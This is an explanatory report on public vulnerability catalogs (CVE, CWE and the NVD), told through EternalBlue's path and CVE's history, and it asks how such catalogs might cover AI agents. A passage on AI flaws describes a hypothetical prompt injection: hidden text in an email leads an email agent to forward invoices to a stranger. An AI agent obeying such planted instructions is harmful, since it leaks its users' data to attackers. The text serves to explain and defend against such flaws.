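# Shared vulnerability catalogs for AI agents: lessons from CVE, CWE and the NVD

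## What a vulnerability catalog does

A vulnerability catalog is a public list of security flaws in computer products. Each entry pairs a lasting identifier with a record of the flaw, so that the product's maker, the researcher who found the flaw and the administrator who has to fix it know they mean the same flaw. Software security relies on three such shared resources. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) names individual flaws, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts the kinds of mistake that cause them. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, runs both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity ratings and product data to the CVE names.

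CVE opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) projects more than 60,000 new entries in 2026 alone. Since about 2020, people have also tried to catalog the failures of AI models and AI agents in the same way, but it isn't obvious how much of the existing system applies to them. Following one flaw through that system is the easiest way to see what it does.

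### The path of CVE-2017-0144

Windows computers share files and printers over a network using a message format called Server Message Block (SMB). CVE-2017-0144 is a flaw in the part of Windows that answered messages in the oldest version of the format, SMBv1. An attacker who could reach that part over the network could send it a specially crafted packet and then run any program on the machine. This ability, called remote code execution, is among the most serious that a flaw can give an attacker.

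The US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about the Windows flaw behind its hacking tool EternalBlue years before Microsoft did. The agency used the tool for more than five years, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2020). Some officials thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit Long Before It Was* (2017). The agency told Microsoft only after learning that others had obtained the tool. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the supplier about a flaw, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. In this case, the NSA delayed for years without Microsoft's agreement.

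The flaw then needed a CVE ID. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organizations that may assign these IDs within a stated scope. Large suppliers generally number the flaws in their own products. *What is CVE?*, an explainer from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, gives Microsoft as an example. So the supplier wrote the record for this flaw, although it had the most to lose from an unflattering one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the closest scope still gets the first chance to assign an ID. If it refuses, or doesn't respond for 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising organization decides whether someone else should assign one.

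The ID contains only a year and a serial number. Microsoft reserved it on September 9, 2016, but a neighboring ID has the same reservation date, so Microsoft probably reserved a batch of IDs that day. We can't infer from the date when the NSA's warning arrived.

Microsoft released the patch on March 14, 2017, and described it in *MS17-010* (2017). Two days later US-CERT, the government's alert team, urged users and administrators to apply it. That notice, *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), is now filed under the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors CVE. The CVE record came out on March 17, three days after the patch. Today's rules allow at most about three days between announcing an ID and publishing its record.

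The CVE Program's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017) is a thin record in which Microsoft named the product, listed Windows versions, described the attack in a sentence and linked to its own advisory. The patch fixed six flaws, each with its own ID, because the program gives separate IDs to flaws that a supplier could fix independently. Four of the other five also allowed remote code execution, and Microsoft distinguished CVE-2017-0144 from those four only by saying it was different. The program's current rules call for enough detail to tell similar flaws apart. The record also omits Windows Server 2016 from the field that lists affected versions, although the prose description includes it, so software that read only that field would have missed every such server.

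Catching this kind of thing is part of what enrichment is for. The NVD copies each new CVE record automatically, within about an hour of publication, and then analysts, who work for a contractor, add to it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General lists four tasks:

- rate the severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that runs from 0 to 10;
- classify the cause with CWE;
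- collect references;
- define the affected products in Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme that software can read.

Analysts spend the most time on product names. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2017-0144* (2017), a European copy of the NVD record, shows the result for this flaw. The analysts named the vulnerable component `cpe:2.3:a:microsoft:server_message_block:1.0` and linked it to fifteen Windows entries, including Windows Server 2016, with a logical "and", so a machine counts as vulnerable if it has the component and runs one of those systems. They also added eight Siemens medical products, including ultrasound machines. A hospital relying only on Microsoft's list would have had no reason to check them.

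Severity depended more on judgment. NIST's analysts scored the flaw 8.8, assuming that the attack is easy but requires an ordinary account on the target. The security company Tenable assigned 8.1 to its check for the whole group of flaws, assuming that the attack is hard but requires no account.

The record does not state what caused the flaw. In the field for the cause, Microsoft entered "Remote Code Execution," which describes what an attacker gains rather than the mistake in the code. NIST and CISA both entered a code meaning that they lacked the information. Microsoft's engineers must have understood the mistake in order to fix it, and attack code was public within weeks. More than nine years later, the record of one of the best-known flaws in computing still does not identify the mistake that other programmers need to avoid.

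A catalog record can help protect machines only once someone finds which ones have the flaw. Scanners, programs that check computers for known flaws, do this. Tenable's *MS17-010* (2017) documents a check published on March 20, 2017 for the company's scanner, Nessus. The check tests a machine from outside, without a password. Another check logs in and looks for the missing patch, and Tenable's *WannaCry 2.0* describes checks that log in as more accurate. The reference list for the outside check shows why a common name is useful. For one patch, it gives a Microsoft bulletin number, ten Microsoft article numbers, six numbers from the SecurityFocus database, a US military notice number and six CVE IDs. An administrator who has one of these identifiers needs a way to find the others, and the CVE ID is the one that the supplier, the NVD, CISA and the scanner company all use.

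The last step, installing the patch, is up to the machine's owner. On April 14, 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On May 12, 59 days after the patch came out, the WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue to spread. Fortune (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries, and SC Magazine put the number of infected computers above 300,000. By then the vulnerability had a name, a record, a scanner check and a patch, but many owners hadn't installed the patch. Others ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Microsoft issued an emergency fix for XP only after the outbreak, and the CVE record still doesn't list XP among the affected versions.

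People kept adding to the record long afterwards. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in February 2022 and gave federal agencies until August of that year to patch it. In February 2025 its analysts rated exploitation as "active" but answered "no" to whether an attacker could automate the attack. That answer is hard to reconcile with the fact that a program had used the flaw to copy itself around the world.

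### Four products that people confuse

CVE, CWE and the NVD hold different kinds of information, though they are easy to mistake for one database because they draw on one another. None of them is an incident log, which holds yet another kind.

| Product | What one entry stands for | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name list (CVE) | One flaw in particular products | A CNA, often the supplier | CVE-2017-0144 |
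| Taxonomy of causes (CWE) | One kind of mistake | MITRE | CWE-319, sending sensitive data unencrypted |
| Enriched database (NVD) | One CVE entry with added data | Analysts under contract to NIST | CVE-2017-0144, severity 8.8, with Siemens devices |
| Incident log | One event | Whoever investigates or reports the event | WannaCry, May 2017 |

The CVE list has one record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and its main purpose is to identify each one by name. NIST's NVD adds data to these records, so it would soon have nothing new to enrich if CVE stopped. When the NVD falls behind, as it has since February 2024, CVE still names new vulnerabilities, but automated tools lose much of the product data they need.

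CWE catalogs the kinds of mistakes programmers keep making, which neither CVE nor the NVD can do. MITRE drew it up partly from the flaws already in CVE, and a CNA should now cite a CWE category in each new record. After a supplier patches a vulnerability, the same kind of weakness will turn up again in the next product, whose programmers have never heard of the earlier flaw.

Incidents don't match up one to one with vulnerabilities. Several incidents can involve the same flaw, and a single incident can involve more than one. WannaCry and Petya, both ransomware, used EternalBlue to exploit the same Windows flaw, but by Tenable's account Petya first got in through a Microsoft Office flaw, CVE-2017-0199. A flaw can also have no incident at all. In January 2020 the NSA reported a different Windows flaw to Microsoft, this time without first turning it into a weapon, and Microsoft had seen nobody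 exploit it. Many incidents involve no product flaw, such as when an employee gives a password to a caller who claims to be from the help desk. CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities comes closest to joining the two kinds of list, but it records only that attackers have used a flaw and omits the victims and the damage.

### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, incidents and AI flaws

In this report, a vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product that someone can use to break its security, such as CVE-2017-0144. The CVE Program's definition also includes conditions or "behaviors" that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

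A weakness is a general type of mistake that causes vulnerabilities, such as failing to check input or sending data across a network in readable form. The CVE Program cites CVE-2020-29380 as an instance of the second mistake to show that what counts as a vulnerability changes over time. Programmers once considered plain-text protocols normal, but a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may now treat the same design as a vulnerability.

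An incident is an event in which harm or a near miss occurred, whatever the cause. WannaCry was one.

The remaining term, AI flaw, depends on a few others. An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of data and uses them to turn an input, usually text, into an output. Its behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, so when it misbehaves there is often no faulty line of code. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, accounts or files so that it can take actions as well as answer. It acts through a tool connection. The model produces a request, such as "find the latest invoices in this mailbox," other software carries it out with whatever permissions the user has granted, and the result goes back to the model as text.

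Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model follows it as an instruction. It can work because the user's instructions and the fetched material reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart.

Suppose a company has an agent that handles email. A stranger emails the company a message with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to a given address. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads the instruction and forwards the invoices. An AI flaw is any reproducible behavior of an AI model or agent that breaks its security or safety policy, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability. The email agent has a flaw if the trick works again when someone repeats it, and the forwarding of the invoices was also an incident. The trick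 need not work every time to count as reproducible, since a model may follow the same text on one try and ignore it on the next.

It is harder to say whether there was a vulnerability. The definition requires the flaw to be in a product, and the fault could lie with the model, with the software that connects it to the mailbox, or with the company that let it send mail to strangers. The CVE Program bars its CNAs from assigning or refusing an ID solely because a product uses AI, and leaves much of the rest to their judgment. Some AI flaws are clearly outside the definition. For example, a model that gives out poison recipes whenever someone frames the request as fiction violates its supplier's safety policy but doesn't make anyone's computer less secure.

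### The question for AI agents

The Windows flaw was an easy case in some respects, because it had one supplier, numbered versions and a patch whose absence a scanner could detect. The email agent may have several suppliers, and one of them can replace the underlying model without any action by the company that uses the agent. A list of names, a list of causes, or a log of what went wrong and where might still be useful, but each would cost money every year.

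They would also have to last. The record of CVE-2017-0144 links to entries for the same flaw in two independent databases, SecurityFocus and SecurityTracker. Both links are now tagged "Broken Link" in the NVD's copy, but the CVE number still leads to a record that its maintainers updated in October 2025. Which of the four products do AI agents need, and what would it take to maintain them for decades?

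## 1999 to 2008: how CVE, NVD and CWE were created

In the late 1990s, a company could buy a scanner to check its computers for known flaws, but it had no good way to tell which scanner checked for more of them. Steven Christey, who audited network security at MITRE, had this problem when choosing one. One tool's makers claimed 400 checks and another's claimed 200. In Route Fifty's *CVE*, an article for the CVE list's tenth anniversary, Christey recalled finding that the two covered about the same number of distinct problems. The makers counted differently, and each used its own names for the problems.

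The stock example of inconsistent naming was a flaw in phf, a small phone-book program that came with some early web servers. The flaw let anyone who could reach the program over the web run commands on the server. In *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, Martin, Christey and Baker listed what a dozen organizations called this flaw in 1998. The mailing list Bugtraq called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family", Purdue University called it "http_escshellcmd", and Carnegie Mellon's CERT called it "CA-96.06.cgi_example_code". Only two of the twelve names matched, and those two differed in capitalization. An administrator whose scanner reported one of these names had to work out which name the software's supplier had used for the fix.

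### The proposal at Purdue

Christey and his colleague David Mann were trying to connect all of MITRE's security tools to one database, and they presented their solution at a workshop at Purdue in January 1999. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes their attempt to count the known flaws in NFS, a system that Unix computers use to share files. One scanner had 13 checks for NFS problems, all of which pointed to the same six CERT advisories. A commercial database had 20 entries and another had four. To find out how many flaws there were, someone had to read all the descriptions and match them by hand.

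Matching by hand also quickly becomes harder as the number of sources grows. Translating between every pair of *n* databases takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate mappings, or 66 for the twelve organizations that had named the phf flaw. If each organization instead maps its own entries to one shared list, twelve mappings are enough, and a newcomer has to understand only that list.

Translating through a middle list can be less precise than translating directly. Entries also rarely match one to one, so Mann and Christey suggested recording whether an outside entry equals a listed flaw, includes it along with others, or merely overlaps with it. The first two relations can link outside entries to each other. For example, if a CERT advisory includes a listed flaw and a scanner's check equals that flaw, the advisory includes what the scanner checks for. Overlap can't be used this way, because two entries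 can each overlap with the same listed flaw and have nothing to do with each other.

By the end of April 1999, MITRE had a draft list of 663 flaws and could make the comparison Christey had originally wanted. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) reported on two unnamed security tools. The first had 340 entries and covered 197 of the listed flaws, while the second had 320 entries and covered 270. The comparison isn't quite fair to the first tool, because 100 of its entries matched nothing on the draft list and some of those may have been real flaws that MITRE had missed. Still, a buyer who went by the advertised number of entries would have picked the tool that covered fewer of the listed flaws.

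### Why the list held only names

Mann and Christey wanted each CVE entry to have a unique name and a description just long enough to tell the flaw from similar ones. They chose to leave out severity, cause, affected systems and fixes.

One idea behind CVE came from the history of chemistry. According to MITRE slides by Coley (2015), it came in 1998 from a *Scientific American* article on the periodic table. Lavoisier and his colleagues drew up a plain list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table. Mann and Christey argued that security was still at the stage before Mendeleev. Researchers had not agreed on any of the proposed ways to classify vulnerabilities, but they knew enough to start a list, which would give them a common language for discussing what they still disagreed on. The editorial board that later reviewed the list took the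 same view. In *The nomenclature process in other fields* (1999), an email to the board's mailing list, a writer who signed as "mike" recalled an earlier working group's discovery that "a taxonomy is more than we want to do."

Mann and Christey also expected people to disagree about every extra field. MITRE had tried to record which operating system each flaw affected. Listing every version with every combination of patches would have taken an overwhelming amount of testing, while a choice of four (Unix, Microsoft, Macintosh and other) gave too little detail, so they gave up for the time being. Because MITRE couldn't settle a field as innocuous as "affected operating system" on its own, they doubted that a whole industry could.

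The last reason was commercial. Users kept asking MITRE to add risk levels, suppliers' names and information about fixes. Martin and colleagues explained that MITRE refused partly because of the work involved and partly because it would have been competing with companies that sold vulnerability databases. The concern about competition probably mattered as much as the argument from chemistry, since some of those companies sat on the editorial board and supplied much of the raw data.

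Baker and colleagues admitted that leaving so much out "drastically reduces the direct utility" of the list. An administrator couldn't learn from an entry how to fix the vulnerability. They called the list a dictionary rather than a database, and said its narrow scope had kept the project moving.

Anyone making even a bare list has to decide how finely to divide things. Mann and Christey compared this to listing animals, where one list might have an entry for bears, another for grizzly bears and a third for Kodiak bears. A list of vulnerabilities could have one entry for all buffer overflows (where a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there) or thousands of entries for particular overflows in particular versions. They proposed copying the intermediate level of detail that existing tools used.

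### From report to entry

The editorial board first met on May 9, 1999, at a security conference in Baltimore. The CVE Program says the board began with 19 members. *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (Jackson, 2000) lists the 19 organizations, which included Cisco, IBM, two universities, a Defense Department office and several companies that sold competing scanners. Martin and colleagues put the starting number at 12, so the board probably grew during its first months.

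The board's first job was to check MITRE's draft. It took the easy cases first and left the disputed ones for later, so the public list opened in September with 321 entries, compared with 663 in the draft. At the launch, board members from competing companies staffed a CVE booth together at a trade conference. The newsletter Security Wire Digest reported "mixed reviews," according to a summary in CVE's *1999 Industry News Coverage (Archive)*.

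MITRE processed new flaws slowly and carefully. Its analysts collected reports from mailing lists, advisories and the databases of board members. A program compared each report with all the others by keyword, giving more weight to rare words such as product names, and showed an analyst the ten or so closest matches. The analyst decided which reports described the same flaw. If the flaw was new, Christey, the list's editor, gave it a candidate number such as CAN-1999-0067, the number for phf.

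Christey then sent candidates to the board in batches of 20 to 50. Members could vote to accept a candidate, accept it with small changes, send it back for major changes or reject it. They could also say they were still reviewing it or had no opinion. A member was supposed to accept a candidate only if the supplier had acknowledged the flaw, the member or someone the member trusted had reproduced it, or another party had confirmed it. Christey announced an interim decision and allowed at least four working days for objections. If the candidate passed, its prefix changed from CAN to CVE, so CAN-1999-0067 became CVE-1999-0067.

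For researchers, a CVE number was also a form of credit. Larry Cashdollar, who has found more than 300 listed flaws, planned to have a T-shirt printed after reaching ten. He told Dark Reading (*An Uncommon 20 Years of Commonly Enumerating Vulns*, 2020) that nobody applied for a number in the early days. A researcher posted a finding to a mailing list, other readers tested it, and someone at MITRE might decide that it deserved a number.

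The voting fell behind, and in May 2002 the list had 2,032 accepted entries and 2,325 candidates still waiting. Some candidates concerned obscure software and came from researchers whom no board member knew, so they might never get enough votes, although the flaws could well be real. Changing the prefix from CAN to CVE when a candidate was accepted also caused trouble. Every company that used the names had to update its database, and a search for the old name could miss the new one. Martin and colleagues were already considering a single permanent number with the status in a separate field. The program later dropped the CAN prefix, and today a flaw has its CVE ID from the moment someone reserves it.

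MITRE also had its first backlog within two years of the launch. In the summer of 2000, ten organizations gave it copies of their databases, which contained about 8,400 reports of older flaws. By the spring of 2002, analysts had rejected 2,500 as duplicates or as outside the definition. Another 3,900 were too vague to use without more information, and 1,100 needed further study. The remaining 900 became 563 candidates. While the analysts worked through these reports, reports of new flaws accumulated. MITRE hoped to address this partly by having suppliers and researchers put candidate numbers in their first announcements. It began giving a few organizations blocks of numbers that they could assign themselves. These organizations were the forerunners of today's numbering authorities.

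### When to split and when to merge

CVE's editors needed rules for deciding, for example, whether four mistakes in one mail program counted as one vulnerability or four. They called these rules content decisions, and revised the two most important ones for a year and a half before settling them in early 2001.

Under one rule, flaws in the same program shared a number if they were of the same type and affected the same versions, and the description had to mention each of them. Otherwise they got separate numbers. If three of the four mistakes in the mail program are buffer overflows, two of them in versions 1 and 2 and the third only in version 2, the first two share a number and the third gets its own. The fourth, a mistake in how the program handles links between files, also gets its own, which makes three numbers in total.

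The other rule covered one type of flaw that appeared in several programs. If the supplier shipped the programs together as one package, such as the Unix printing programs, flaws of that type in the same versions shared a number. Microsoft Word and PowerPoint counted as separate packages because people could install one without the other.

The editors often had only a supplier's short advisory to go on, so a count of the actual mistakes in the code would have changed every time someone published more detail. Type and version were usually public from the start, so two analysts working separately would tend to reach the same number, and later news was less likely to force the editors to split or merge entries. The rules still failed in places. Neither worked well when a flaw in a shared library, which is code that many programs use, appeared in dozens of programs at once.

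Today's rule divides flaws more finely than the 2001 rules did, giving separate IDs to those that a supplier could fix independently. Under the 2001 rules, some of the five remote code execution flaws fixed by Microsoft's March 2017 patch, including the one EternalBlue used, might well have shared an ID, so CVE counts from 2001 and 2017 aren't quite comparable.

Some problems didn't fit any rule. Suppliers shipped dozens or perhaps hundreds of well-known accounts without a password, and a separate entry for each would have swamped the list. The board had introduced the word "exposures" partly for conditions like these, which aren't flaws in themselves but can help an attacker. In 2002, MITRE was still setting such reports aside for study.

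### Why MITRE, and who paid

In 1999, companies owned the best lists of vulnerabilities. One of the most complete belonged to Internet Security Systems, a scanner company, which held the copyright and didn't let others distribute it freely. Mann and Christey concluded that a shared list also had to be "politically" sharable, and they recommended that a consortium or some commercially neutral party maintain it.

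The board included competing companies, and MITRE, whose charter is to serve the public interest, kept the list and moderated the discussions. "We realized that Mitre was well-positioned to do this," Christey told Route Fifty in 2009. That is MITRE's own account, and it leaves out the obvious practical advantage that MITRE had already built the draft. But MITRE's neutrality did help with the suppliers, because companies that would never have cited a competitor's name for a flaw were willing to cite a CVE name.

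Government buyers also encouraged the use of CVE names. In 2002 NIST recommended that federal agencies use them, and in June 2004 the Defense Information Systems Agency began requiring them in certain security products. The number of products moving toward support for CVE names rose from 15 in October 1999 to 81 in May 2002. By January 2006 it was over 230, according to an email to the board quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Happy Birthday, CVE!*. Most of these were declarations of intent, and only 53 products had passed MITRE's formal check.

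At first, no single agency took long-term responsibility for funding CVE. CVE's sponsor page credits MITRE and twelve federal agencies and programs with past funding, including the Air Force, NASA, the Treasury, the Internal Revenue Service and the NSA. In February 2001, senior officials formed a council to find a more lasting arrangement. Under CVE's *Senior Advisory Council Charter* (2001), one of its tasks was to "work on a strategy to assure funding" for the core activity. The Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks of September 2001, took over the funding in about 2003.

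We know roughly what the department paid from a security blogger's public-records request, which took almost a year and produced 673 pages (Rants of a deranged squirrel, *2005 CVE Program FOIA Results*, 2006). From October 2003 to the beginning of May 2004, MITRE billed the department about $1.65 million for CVE and two related projects together, with no separate figure for CVE. Over those seven months, that works out at about $2.8 million a year. The blogger estimated $3.2 million because he or she treated the period as half a year. The contract's total funding was $4.72 million, and MITRE seems to have used nearly all of it by the end of January 2005.

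### From ICAT to the NVD

MITRE refused to add severity, products and fixes to CVE, but Peter Mell, a computer scientist at NIST, was already working on a related tool called ICAT. It began as a way to find descriptions of published attacks and see which ones were popular, as Mell (1999) explained in *Understanding the World of Your Enemy With I-CAT (Internet-Categorization of Attacks Toolkit)*. After CVE appeared, Mell reorganized ICAT around the CVE names and kept the acronym, though it no longer stood for anything. In July 2000, ICAT was an index of 700 important vulnerabilities with links to patches, according to a NIST (2000) bulletin.

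ICAT was useful, but Mell updated it only every three or four weeks. He told Route Fifty that this was "just rotten" for a vulnerability database (*NIST relaunches database of IT vulnerabilities*, 2005). In July 2004 Homeland Security promised money for a better version. The money was late, but Mell started without it. He read about five programming books and wrote roughly 90 percent of the code himself. The department's money arrived in time to pay for the analysts who would keep the data current.

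The National Vulnerability Database replaced ICAT in July 2005, and NIST announced it in August. It copied new CVE entries within minutes. Mell's slides from that December, *The National Vulnerability Database* (2005), promised full analysis within hours and listed what the analysis added to a CVE entry:

- a severity rating;
- the suppliers, products and version numbers affected;
- the type of vulnerability and what an attacker could gain from it;
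- whether an attacker could use it from a distance;
- links to government alerts, suppliers' advisories and automated tests for the flaw.

Lemos (2005), in *NIST, DHS add national vulnerability database to mix*, asked whether the NVD improved on existing databases or merely added another. Mell answered that the NVD gave away all its data without licensing restrictions and wouldn't delay publication to benefit paying customers, so other companies could build the data into their products. Christey welcomed the NVD because people had been asking CVE for things it was never meant to provide.

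The promise of analysis within hours depended on a low volume of new vulnerabilities. NIST (2005) reported about ten a day in October 2005, while the forecast of 60,000 entries for 2026 comes to more than 160 a day. One department now paid for both the names and the analysis, so a budget problem there could stop both.

NIST later replaced some of its own labels with the shared standards CVSS, CWE and CPE. NIST's *General Information* (2022) lists all three as part of the NVD's current enrichment.

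CPE addresses the problem that Mann and Christey couldn't solve. One company's inventory may list a product as "Windows Server 2016" and another's as "Win2016 Std," and a program can't safely assume they are the same. A CPE name has fixed positions for the kind of product (application, operating system or hardware), the supplier, the product and the version. A computer can then compare the names in a vulnerability record with those in an inventory and list the machines that need attention. Someone still has to find out which products and versions a vulnerability affects, and a standard format doesn't make that quicker.

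### Working out a severity score

Severity ratings were as inconsistent as names, because suppliers and security companies each used their own scales. In 2003 a council that advises the US government on infrastructure commissioned a group of experts to design a common scale, and in 2004 it presented the result, CVSS. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, took over CVSS in 2005 and published version 1 that year, version 2 in 2007 and version 3 in 2015. The worked example below uses version 3.1, from 2019, which kept version 3's formula for the basic score.

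An analyst doesn't choose the score directly. The analyst answers eight questions about the flaw, each answer stands for a number, and a formula combines the numbers. FIRST defines the answers. The score is supposed to reflect the flaw itself, on the assumption of a reasonable worst case, and users can adjust it for their own circumstances. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, give the numbers. Take a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit at will, and that gives the attacker complete control of the machine:

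| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low: it works reliably | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need first? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much secret data can leak (confidentiality)? | High: all of it | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker alter (integrity)? | High: anything | 0.56 |
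| How far can the attacker shut it down (availability)? | High: completely | 0.56 |
| Does the damage cross into a separately protected system? | No | None; selects the formula |

The last three numbers give the impact. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87

Multiplying the remainders means that each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. One high answer alone would give 3.60, two give 5.18 and three give 5.87. The first four numbers give the exploitability, which is how easy the attack is:

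Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76. The formula always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 9.8, which is critical because it is at least 9.0. If the damage crossed into a separately protected system, a different version of the formula would apply. Its result for this flaw would be above the maximum, so the score would be 10.

The same arithmetic explains the two scores of the EternalBlue flaw. NIST assumed that the attacker needs an ordinary user account, which changes one 0.85 to 0.62, lowers exploitability to 2.84 and gives a score of 8.8. Tenable assumed a harder attack, which changes 0.77 to 0.44 and gives 8.1. Someone who assumed an easy attack and no account would have got 9.8.

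The constants are in a sense arbitrary. FIRST's working group sorted a set of real vulnerabilities by judgment into five levels of severity, then hired mathematicians to find a formula that reproduced the sorting, which they couldn't match exactly. The specification has no explanation for the constants, or for a term for crossing damage that the mathematicians raised to the 15th power. Mell and colleagues later had twelve of the system's own experts compare 66 common combinations of answers with one another. The formula's scores were on average 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' rankings, and never more than 0.40 away. So the formula captures its maintainers' views of severity, but the study didn't test whether they are right about which flaws do the most harm.

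### CWE and the causes of flaws

By 2005 CVE had thousands of entries, and MITRE could attempt the classification that Mann and Christey had put off. Programmers needed it because a list of particular buffer overflows in other people's products does little to help them avoid overflows in their own code, as Baker and colleagues had noted in 1999. Companies had also begun to sell tools that search source code for mistakes, and each company had its own names for the mistakes, so buyers faced the same naming problem that Christey had with scanners.

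NIST held a workshop on such tools in August 2005. The same year, MITRE compiled PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, in which Christey sorted more than a thousand real CVE entries under nearly 300 kinds of mistake. Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw had published a list for programmers called *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, and CLASP, a guide to secure development, contained another. MITRE merged PLOVER, these two lists and others into the Common Weakness Enumeration, with funding from Homeland Security. It released a first draft in 2006 and version 1.0 in September 2008. Martin (2007), in *Certifying Applications for Known Security Weaknesses*, gave the goal as better software "with respect to known security issues within source code."

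CWE now arranges weaknesses on four main levels, so it can include a general mistake along with more specific forms of it. A pillar is the most general kind of mistake, and there are ten of them. A class is narrower but doesn't depend on any particular programming language or technology. A base weakness is specific enough to suggest how to find or prevent it, and a variant is tied to a particular language, technology or situation.

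For example, CVE-1999-0003, one of the first CVE entries, concerned ToolTalk, a service that let programs on Unix computers exchange messages. An attacker could take control of the machine by sending the service more data than it had set aside room for. The extra data overwrote neighboring memory on the stack, where a program keeps its short-term data, including the address of the instruction to run next.

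| Level | Entry | What went wrong in ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime | The program mishandled something it was using |
| Class | CWE-119, improper restriction of operations within the bounds of a memory buffer | It went outside the memory set aside for the data |
| Base | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | It wrote there, rather than only reading |
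| Variant | CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow | The memory it overwrote was on the stack |

The table leaves out one intermediate class, and the full hierarchy isn't a strict tree, since a weakness can have more than one parent. Some branches also end at the base level. The phf flaw, in which a web visitor's text ended up in a command that the server ran, belongs under CWE-78, operating-system command injection, a base weakness with no variants below it.

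Different users need different levels. A manager tracking whether memory errors are becoming rarer can count them by class. The author of a code-checking tool needs the variant, because a program detects a stack overflow differently from other kinds of overflow. An analyst who has only a supplier's vague advisory may only be able to assign a class, or may record no weakness, as NIST and CISA did with EternalBlue.

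The list of weaknesses, unlike the list of elements, keeps growing as people build new kinds of things. Christey gave the example of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that then runs in other visitors' browsers. It became an issue only when attackers began to use the web to deliver malicious code. MITRE has since had to add entries for hardware and, more recently, for AI.

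## 2009 to 2023: growth, shared numbering and early warnings

The CVE list had more than 38,000 entries on its tenth anniversary in October 2009 and more than 63,000 by September 2014, according to CVE Program press releases. Steve Christey Coley, who had proposed the list in 1999 as Steven Christey, was still its editor. MITRE had started with 321 entries and a board that voted on each one. The list was now growing by several thousand entries a year, and the ID format was the first part of the system to prove too small.

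### Running out of digits

The original ID format had a year and four digits, as in CVE-2014-0160 (Heartbleed), which allowed at most 9,999 IDs a year. In January 2014 MITRE changed the format to allow five or more digits after the year, without changing existing IDs. In September, Coley thought it "too close to call" whether the year would pass 9,999. MITRE promised to issue at least one five-digit ID by January 13, 2015 regardless, which gave others a deadline for supporting the new format.

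Adding a fifth digit to CVE serial numbers took about a year, because other companies had written software that expected four. A program that kept only the first four would read CVE-2014-10001 as CVE-2014-1000, a different flaw, and an administrator might then patch the wrong product. MITRE couldn't fix those programs itself, so it published test data for them and publicly named 19 early adopters, including Microsoft, Oracle and NIST's NVD.

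### Weeks or months for an ID

Longer ID numbers didn't make the work of assigning them easier. In 2015 and early 2016, some researchers waited weeks or months for an ID, and others got no answer. MITRE also rejected some requests because the list didn't cover the affected products. Researchers could still publish without an ID, but the flaw then had no common name, as was the case for flaws in 1998.

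The number of flaws CVE missed is uncertain. *Closing the CVE gap*, from the software security company Black Duck, summarizes an investigation by the magazine CSO that compared CVE with a commercial database called VulnDB. Of the 14,914 vulnerabilities VulnDB listed for 2015, 6,356, or about 43 percent, had no CVE ID. Other estimates were nearer 35 percent. A MITRE spokesperson replied that other databases define a vulnerability differently and so get different totals. The objection is fair, since Christey had seen the same thing with scanners in 1999 and VulnDB's owner was selling broader coverage. But CVE board members agreed that there was a gap.

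On March 21, 2016, MITRE explained that requests had surged as manufacturers connected more kinds of devices to the internet, and admitted that it "did not anticipate this rate of growth" (CVE Program, *2016 News & Events (Archive)*, 2016).

By then Kurt Seifried, a Red Hat employee on the CVE board, had proposed an alternative called Distributed Weakness Filing (DWF). SecurityWeek described it as a simple system that would rely on the community rather than on one organization. On March 17, MITRE announced its own plan in *Very Important Message for the Editorial Board*, in which Sain (2016) apologized for poor communication and said that a pilot would start four days later. The pilot would quickly issue a second kind of ID, without the usual description and references. These IDs would include codes for the issuing organization and its country. MITRE would keep them off the main list, perhaps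 merging the two sets later.

The pilot could have given one flaw two names again, as the old CAN prefix had. Brian Martin, a board member who writes as jericho, complained that MITRE hadn't asked the board first. Williams (2017) reproduced the complaint in an email to the board, *RE: On the topic of MITRE/Board transparency*. Some members objected to the pilot, and MITRE withdrew it by the day it was due to begin.

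### The Open Source Vulnerability Database

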